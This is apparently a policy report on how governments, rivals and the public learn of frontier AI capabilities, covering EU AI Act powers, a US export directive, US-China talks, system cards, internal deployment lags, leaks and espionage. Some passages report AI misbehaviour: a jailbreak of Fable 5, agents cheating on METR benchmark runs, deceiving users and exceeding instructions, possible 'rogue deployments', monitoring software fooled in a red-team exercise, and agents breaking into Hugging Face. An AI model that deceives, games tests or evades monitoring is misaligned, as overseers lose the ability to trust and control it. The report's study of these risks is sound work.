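Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15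 million, whichever is higher.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU AI Office's powers, whose conditions any company can read in advance, with Executive Order 14409, whose threshold is classified. It also reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If a developer reveals a weakness, the AI Office could use the finding to fine it, whereas UK AISI gives advice.

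The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules for only a few months, so there is little record yet, and the Act's confidentiality rules would keep much of what the office obtains from the public. In one publicly known case, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access separately. It began testing Mythos 5 in early September 2026 after months of talks, The Next Web reports. The model had been in use since at least June 12, so ENISA was about three months behind the first users. Anthropic had meanwhile launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

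The legal powers might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. They apply to models on the EU market, and a developer that gives a model only to American partners can argue that it has not put the model on that market. Restricted models are also the ones a cybersecurity agency most needs to know the abilities of.

### The directive of June 12

The US government's most drastic intervention came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

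The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company under the order, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the flaw was.

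Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because the directive applied by nationality. It covered a French citizen in Chicago but not an American in Paris, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to establish the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that can identify users' nationality. With such controls, developers could respond to a future order by cutting off only foreigners.

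Mythos 5 partially returned in late June, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. The White House and Anthropic also began work on a framework for judging how severe a model's flaws are.

Foreign governments already knew about Fable 5 before the directive, because Anthropic had announced it and UK AISI had spent weeks on its safeguards. The directive stopped foreigners from checking anything further for at least several weeks. It also shut out some of Anthropic's own employees. If the government applied the same terms to an unreleased model, foreign testers could not examine it at all, and foreign researchers at the company could not work with it.

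The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. By August, Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty" (models and computing that a country controls itself), and notes that British companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a national frontier model. Such a model would free Britain from US export orders, but British officials would still not know what the American companies had achieved.

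### Washington and Beijing

China has no agreement that gives it early access to American models, and its companies have trouble using even those already on sale. Global Times' *Chinese cybersecurity expert* reports that many Chinese firms have restricted access to leading foreign models, and that asking security questions can trigger identity checks or account suspensions. Chinese officials therefore depend on published results, their own experts' tests, and whatever the US government decides to tell them.

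In 2026 the United States and China began to set up a direct way to talk about AI. They discussed a dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May, and held the first session in New York on September 20, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry placed the session under the existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, on September 26, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November.

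Bessent has described the channel's purpose most fully. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he calls it an "incident line" and says the two sides first need to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who do not work for any state. Before the Shenzhen talks, he said either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what a government should do after an alert.

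On this description, the channel would carry news of accidents. If a developer found a dangerous new ability in a model during testing, that would not count as an incident, and its government would have nothing to report. The channel would be useful in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, where a victim sees an attack by AI agents and must guess who ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

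Neither government has shown much interest in going further. On the day of the announcement, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," reasoning that a country in the lead does not share (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Less than two weeks before the first session, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless. But Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). That exchange would show each side how the other tests its models, but not the results.

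Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent described an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored.

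There is no public sign that either government has used the incident channel, but this is only weak evidence that neither has, because messages on a working hotline would probably be secret. The encryption weaknesses disclosed on December 5 were an early opportunity to use it, since they were in algorithms that China uses too. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic mention reporting to the US government and to no other. Washington also had a reason not to warn Beijing privately, since doing so would have alerted a rival intelligence service to weaknesses that Americans had not yet finished removing from their own systems.

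### The Paris Call

A wider arrangement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from November 9, 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

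The alerts could give smaller states a direct line to American developers that does not pass through Washington, which they now lack. But the text sets no deadline, so a company could wait a month to send an alert without breaking its word. Like the US-Chinese channel, the Call ties the alerts to incidents. The companies also remain subject to US export orders, so a government that signed the Call could still lose its access in an evening.

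### How Washington learns of Chinese results

The US government has no agreements with Chinese developers like those it has with American ones. It gets most of its publicly available information about Chinese AI from the papers Chinese companies publish and the open-weight models they release, which CAISI then tests.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the Chinese company's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. The newest model it covered, V3.1, had been out for about six weeks, and the oldest, R1, for more than eight months. The next DeepSeek evaluation was much faster. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI (2026) tested it that month and published the results on May 1.

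Anyone can download V4 Pro's parameters, so CAISI could run the model on cloud-based chips without DeepSeek's cooperation. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then ran nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, including two whose questions are not public.

DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were then about two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The largest gaps were on tests missing from DeepSeek's report. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. Officials who had relied on DeepSeek's paper would have underestimated the American lead by about six months. Companies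 in any country have the same incentive to choose flattering tests.

CAISI's eight-month figure compares released American and Chinese models. In September, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", without saying how he measured it. If he was counting unreleased American models, both figures could be right. Neither shows how advanced the Chinese companies' unreleased models were, and CAISI cannot test those. When a Chinese company finds a new ability in an unreleased model, Washington does not learn of it until the company publishes, unless spies or outside observers find out first.

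This route also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' parameters. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models only as an online service. CAISI could test such a model by sending it questions over the internet, but the developer would then receive CAISI's private test questions and could train its next model on them.

Other governments have used CAISI's published evaluations to check Chinese claims. If the administration keeps to its reported June instruction to stop publishing, those governments will have to do the testing themselves. They can test open-weight models without permission if they have the computers and staff.

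## What publications and releases reveal, and how late

Most governments, rivals and members of the public get no briefing on a new American model. They learn what it can do from what its developer publishes, usually on the day of release. Developers now describe their models' behavior at great length, but they seldom give the dates an outsider would need to work out how old the results are.

### What arrives with a release

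The most detailed source is usually the system card, the safety document that a developer issues with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, runs to about 245 pages. It was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it was not putting on general sale, so the public could read about the model but not try it.

The card gives much more information about results than about timing. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. It also reported early signs of very strong abilities during training, but it dated neither those signs nor its discovery of the hacking ability. An outsider can tell that the hacking result came before April 7 but cannot calculate the exact information lag.

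Rivals learn almost nothing about the method. Anthropic described the training material as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Two months later, it used the same sentence in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic also withheld some evidence for its conclusions. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, which raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic concluded that human researchers were responsible, mainly based on interviews with the people involved. The forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive.

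Testing a released product doesn't always reveal what the underlying model can do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same parameters, but Fable 5 passes requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. A foreign agency that tested Fable 5's hacking skills would have measured roughly those of Opus 4.8. It could learn only from the card that the underlying model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of writing attack code.

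Benchmark scores can also be misleadingly high. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. He concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete, and that the error is growing. Benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, but much real research is less clear-cut.

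The documents can change after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on June 11, two days after release, partly because it had changed one of the safeguards the card described. On June 25 it corrected the summary, which had rated the risk from misaligned behavior "low" instead of "very low", so an official who had read only the launch-day summary would have had the wrong rating.

Open-weight models can be released in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when people can use it online, when they can download its parameters, and when a particular user can actually run it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and made it available online on July 16, 2026, then published its parameters 11 days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end AI chips to run it, so a small country's testing institute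 could download K3 in July and still be unable to use it.

### How long models stay inside

The table gives the dates for GPT-4 and five more recent models.

| Model | First internal use or end of training | Announcement | General release | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unknown | November 2025 | November 2025 | Unknown |
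| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None | No end |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | Unknown, but more than 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Early September 2026 | Early September 2026 | Unknown |

Only GPT-4 has dates for both ends of the deployment lag, the time between internal availability and release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* puts internal availability six months before release. OpenAI's 2023 documentation dates the end of training to August 2022, which would make the lag closer to seven months. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of AI reasoning, gives the release months for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

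Anthropic said it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread staff use on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It announced the model 42 days later, after news of it had already leaked. Anthropic's risk report from that February discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6, so a careful reader of the company's safety publications would have underestimated what its staff were using by the end of the month.

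Anthropic released Fable 5, its first generally available model to surpass Mythos Preview in most areas, on June 9, 15 weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview. It still withheld from the public the hacking ability that had made the earlier model famous.

OpenAI may have had GPT-6 Astra internally for much less time before releasing it. The company was still running training experiments on Astra-class models in mid-August. If those runs contributed to the released version, its training ended only a few weeks before release. But staff could have been using earlier versions for much longer, so this doesn't establish a short deployment lag.

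These dates suggest that developers have models internally for a few weeks to half a year before releasing them. The estimate is rough and probably leaves out the longest delays, because the table cannot include models that companies never mention.

Even a short lag matters when companies release models often. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 became generally available about eight weeks apart. If OpenAI had used GPT-6 internally for six weeks before releasing it, its staff would have had a better model than its customers for three quarters of those eight weeks.

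Developers may also know less about their internal models than about the ones they sell, and they can't report results for abilities they haven't looked for. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the public learns about a released model's abilities at or shortly after release, but that it is unclear whether companies test models for internal use as thoroughly.

### METR's test of internal models

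METR has examined the gap between internal and public models more directly than most outsiders can. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026. They also shared private information, such as how their staff used the models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also studied incidents in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had deceived users or exceeded their instructions. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

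METR found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation.

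In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as evidence of a gap between public and internal capabilities. METR's summary does not give the size of that gap in months or benchmark points, and it does not name the internal models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate access, says the exercise also produced a confidential report for each company. Those reports may contain some of the missing detail.

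The public findings were already dated when they appeared. METR carried out the assessment in February and March, and the findings came out about seven weeks later. In those weeks, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments, which a company would find harder to shut down, would become much more plausible "in the coming months". According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR's second exercise ran from August to October, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

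METR assesses a whole company at intervals and does not wait for a product launch, so its reports can in principle cover models that never go on sale, which is an advantage over system cards. An assessment every six months would still miss a model that was introduced and replaced between two rounds.

### Measurements from inside OpenAI

OpenAI began publishing detailed measurements of its own research process with *Research acceleration*, dated September 6, 2026, which mostly covers how much work its researchers hand to coding agents. A second *Research acceleration* report followed on November 18. Both reports give enough dates to calculate how old some of the figures were at publication.

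| What OpenAI measured or found | Date | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday | Mid-August | September 6 | About 3 weeks |
| Agents' success rates on research tasks | January to July | September 6 | 5 weeks for July, over 7 months for January |
| Preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra may have "critical" hacking ability | August 7 | September 6 | 30 days |
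| More than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once | Mid-October | November 18 | About 5 weeks |

The hacking evidence is the closest thing in the table to a capability result. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's risk policy, and the company responded the same day by restricting Astra to more secure research systems. The public learned of the evidence at most 30 days later, because OpenAI released Astra at about the time of the September report and may have disclosed the evidence a few days earlier. The report gives no date on which OpenAI told the US government.

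A three-week delay is short for scientific publishing, but usage was growing so fast that the figures were soon out of date. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports medians of $1,500 for September and $2,400 for October. If OpenAI counted the same way each time, people who read the first report in September saw a figure less than half that month's median.

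The November report also showed that agents were completing more tasks without help. According to iXBT's Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so the increase may not come entirely from better models.

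Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Most of the staff OpenAI asked said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. A rival government that read only the headline figure could easily overestimate how close OpenAI's research was to running without people.

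OpenAI chose to write these reports. It argues that developers should be required to track publicly how far AI is automating their research, but reserves the right to protect security and proprietary information. Google has published some comparable data, according to Naam, while Anthropic had not released the same level of detail by late November.

### Less about methods

Developers now disclose less about how they build models, even as their safety documents have grown longer. In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, training data sources and training compute. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety.

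In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, along with stricter internal review. DeepMind had delayed publication before, with Gopher, but the embargo makes a delay standard for strategic papers. A rival relying on those papers would learn of a new method at least six months late.

Companies are especially protective of measurements from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier developers usually treat these figures as trade secrets. One is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

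OpenAI broke with this practice on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores from GPT-3.5 onward, on a logarithmic scale, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

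Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart also shows a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next, unreleased model. Outsiders could therefore see that a stronger model existed before they knew its name or what it could do. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on the same test data, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Scores are less directly comparable between companies that split text into units differently.

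Perplexity would have been a poor guide to progress in some periods. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training. Anyone tracking OpenAI by perplexity alone would have missed the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic hadn't published equivalent scores, and Mowshowitz guesses that securities law may be one reason. After its stock market debut on November 19, the company entered a quiet period, which restricts what it can say to investors until December 14. It could also face lawsuits over important information missing from its prospectus. However, the quiet period did not prevent Anthropic from announcing the encryption weaknesses with OpenAI on December 5.

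### Claims ahead of the evidence

Companies that need customers and investors also have reasons to announce their goals early. In October 2025, Sam Altman set a public target of an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. That gave outsiders 11 months' notice of what OpenAI hoped to build.

OpenAI announced that it had met the target on September 6, 2026, by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, it disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. This is compatible with the definition, but most readers would probably expect a "research intern"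 to be more independent.

Two days later, Friar (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in a company post, *The Work Now Within Reach*. Nobody outside the other developers could compare it with the models those companies had not released, so the claim applied at most to models known to the public.

Fundraising can also make companies more careful about what they say. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic warned in its own that its chief executive's call to pace AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A foreign official trying to work out whether Anthropic would slow down could learn more from that warning than from the call itself.

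Early claims can be wrong even when they aren't marketing. During the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, Anthropic's staff reported several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. The claims did not hold up on closer inspection, as Anthropic disclosed in the system card. If employees had posted the claims online in March, rivals and governments would have heard false news weeks before the system card came out.

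## Leaks, staff movement, espionage and outside observation

A developer decides when to publish, but it has less control over what its employees tell reporters, what knowledge they take to new jobs, or what a thief copies. Outsiders can therefore hear about a model before its release, and sometimes learn things its developer never meant to publish. Economists have tried to measure how long such news takes to spread in older industries, and their figures give a base rate for comparison with AI.

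### How fast industrial secrets leaked

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how quickly technological information reaches competitors, using data from 100 American firms. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, describe them as a random sample of firms with large research budgets in 13 major manufacturing industries. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew its detailed nature and operation within about a year after the firm developed it.

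Firms in such surveys have to estimate what their competitors know, which is difficult. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen used a 2014 survey that asked similar questions of Belgian companies, mostly small or medium-sized. Of 423 companies, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked, but only 82 could say how long it took. Their average was 14.9 months. A tenth reported less than six months, and 30% reported 18 months or more. Secrets apparently leaked no faster than in Mansfield's time, despite the spread of the internet, though 82 rough estimates are weak evidence. Companies with more outside consultants working on their research were more likely to report a leak.

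*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimates much longer delays from citations. Between US firms, scientific findings took 3.3 years to spread and technology took 4.8 years. A citation appears only after someone has used an idea and written about it, so these figures include much more than the time it took to hear of the idea. Using a rival's idea also takes time. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators of 48 new products needed, on average, about 70% as long as the original developers.

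If AI results leaked as slowly as the industrial secrets Mansfield studied, leaks would hardly matter, because developers would usually have released the model first. OpenAI released GPT-4 about six months after its staff could use it. A leak gives an outsider extra warning only if it happens within weeks or a few months of the result.

### What engineers tell each other

Mansfield thought of this spread as leakage that hurt the innovating firm. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, suggested that some of it might be trade. He interviewed managers at the four largest American steel minimill companies, which make steel from scrap, and at six others chosen at random. All ten routinely exchanged technical know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. That person would usually help if the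 information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and he expected a favor in return. Von Hippel also interviewed managers at Quanex, which other interviewees had named as an exception, and found that it did not routinely exchange know-how.

Von Hippel explained this with a small model in which two rivals each know one useful thing that the other doesn't. A piece of know-how earns a firm R if both firms have it, and R + ΔR if the firm has it alone. If they trade, each earns 2R from two shared pieces. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. Trading is therefore better for both when R is greater than ΔR, the extra value of being the only one to have the know-how. A firm that took its rival's know-how and gave nothing back would earn even more, 2R + ΔR, and leave the rival with R, so trading lasts only if the firms expect to deal with each other again.

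Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's students that they shared most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once it had been awarded, which fits the model. In AI, the model implies that engineers at rival companies might swap fixes for common software problems but would keep quiet about a capability result that put their company ahead. The news governments most want would therefore spread more slowly than routine knowledge.

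Employees don't always act in their firm's interest, though. One steelmaker kept a rolling method secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from a shape no other minimill could make. It apparently lost the advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting.

### Press reports

Reporters often learn about AI companies' plans from staff moves. In late July 2026, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had helped found. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), the news site The Information reported days later that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Readers learned one of OpenAI's hiring priorities and which researcher would be working on it, but not whether the work was succeeding.

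The press can also reveal a model before its developer does. *Fortune* reported on Anthropic's Mythos in late March 2026, before the company announced it. The reporters had the company's own description of the model, from a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. Most press reports about unreleased models have a weaker basis, because they rely on anonymous employees whom readers can't question and who may have heard about the model only from enthusiastic colleagues.

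### Accidental exposure

Days later, Anthropic made another mistake, this time with Claude Code, its tool for writing software. On March 30, 2026, according to *Inside Claude Code*, the company published an update containing a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's source code. A reader noticed, decoded the file and posted the result online, more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, and TechSpot (2026) describes developers dissecting them. People had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic called it "human error, not a security breach" and said that no customer data had been exposed.

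The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The files also described unreleased features. Roy Paz, a security researcher who reviewed the files, found further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch a new model called Capybara, another internal name for Mythos. The leak did not include any model's parameters.

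Outsiders got a detailed method for one part of a product within a day but almost no news of what the new model could do, which is the reverse of the usual order. Rival companies, foreign governments and the public all got the material at the same time. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Accidents like these release authentic material quickly, but a government cannot plan around them because nobody knows when the next one will happen or what it will reveal.

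### Staff who change employers

People who change employers take undocumented knowledge with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have more of it. A researcher who moves to a rival knows which experiments failed, which published results to ignore, and what the old employer's unreleased models could do when the researcher left.

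Staff often move between rival AI companies. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and engineering jobs at ten companies. It found that of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate that OpenAI had kept only 67% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, against 80% at Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much the people who left told their new employers.

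Employers can delay departing staff from taking their knowledge to rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some DeepMind staff from joining competitors for months after they quit. Some senior researchers must spend a year on paid "garden leave". John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said he had a year of garden leave, which would mean he starts in about June 2027.

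OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 within about five months in 2026. If someone left knowing about an unreleased model and spent 12 months on garden leave, the public would probably be using that model or a better one by the end. Their general sense of what works in training would still be useful, so garden leave protects news of particular models better than it protects methods. It also starts only when a person resigns, so it doesn't cover the job interviews before that.

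A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, centered on one such interview. The company sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models, and sued OpenAI a month later. It argued that OpenAI had sought secrets connected with Grok 4, released that July, through a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) reports that she found xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced a theft, or that former xAI employees had used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

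The judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI for good on June 15. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her reasoning that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says it never employed him or acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate case against Li was still active at the time, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether any secret had changed hands, but it means an AI company can ask applicants about their previous work without that alone counting as theft. A careless answer could tell the company about a rival's unreleased model months before the applicant is free to start.

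### Theft

The best-documented case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The dates come from the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* and later reports.

| Date | Event | Time since the theft began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account | 0 to 11 months |
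| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and resigns less than two weeks later | 19 months |
| March 6, 2024 | The Justice Department announces charges | 22 months |
| January 29, 2026 | A jury convicts him on 14 counts | 44 months |
| August 20, 2026 | The judge throws out the seven espionage counts | 51 months |
| September 1, 2026 | The judge sentences him to a day less than a year in prison | 52 months |

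The public first heard of the theft on the day prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). Google had known for a little over two months. According to the indictment, it detected a further upload by Ding in early December 2023. In late December, after learning that he had presented himself as chief executive of a Chinese startup, it locked his access and found the 2022–23 uploads in his network history. Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after it began.

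Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. This material would help a rival build the equipment for training models, but the rival could not learn from it what any Google model could do.

The case is also weaker evidence of state spying than it first appeared. In January, the Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria later acquitted Ding of those charges, finding no indication that he had meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The evidence suggested that he wanted to make money from them. His seven convictions for stealing trade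 secrets stood, and he must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

The court record gives precise dates for the copying but does not establish whether or when any government read the files. Ding told investors in China that he could build a supercomputer by adapting Google's technology, which is the closest the public evidence comes to showing a transfer.

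Court cases also give a skewed picture of theft, because they involve people who were caught and could be arrested. A foreign agency that broke into a developer's network, read its test results and kept quiet would leave no public trace. The lack of a proven case of a government stealing a capability result is therefore weak evidence that none has.

Governments can also pass intelligence to companies. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If that intelligence covers Chinese models, an American developer could hear of a Chinese advance from its own government.

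### What buildings, chips and power reveal

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, much of which is hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. A site that size needs large buildings, a cooling system and either a big grid connection or its own power plant.

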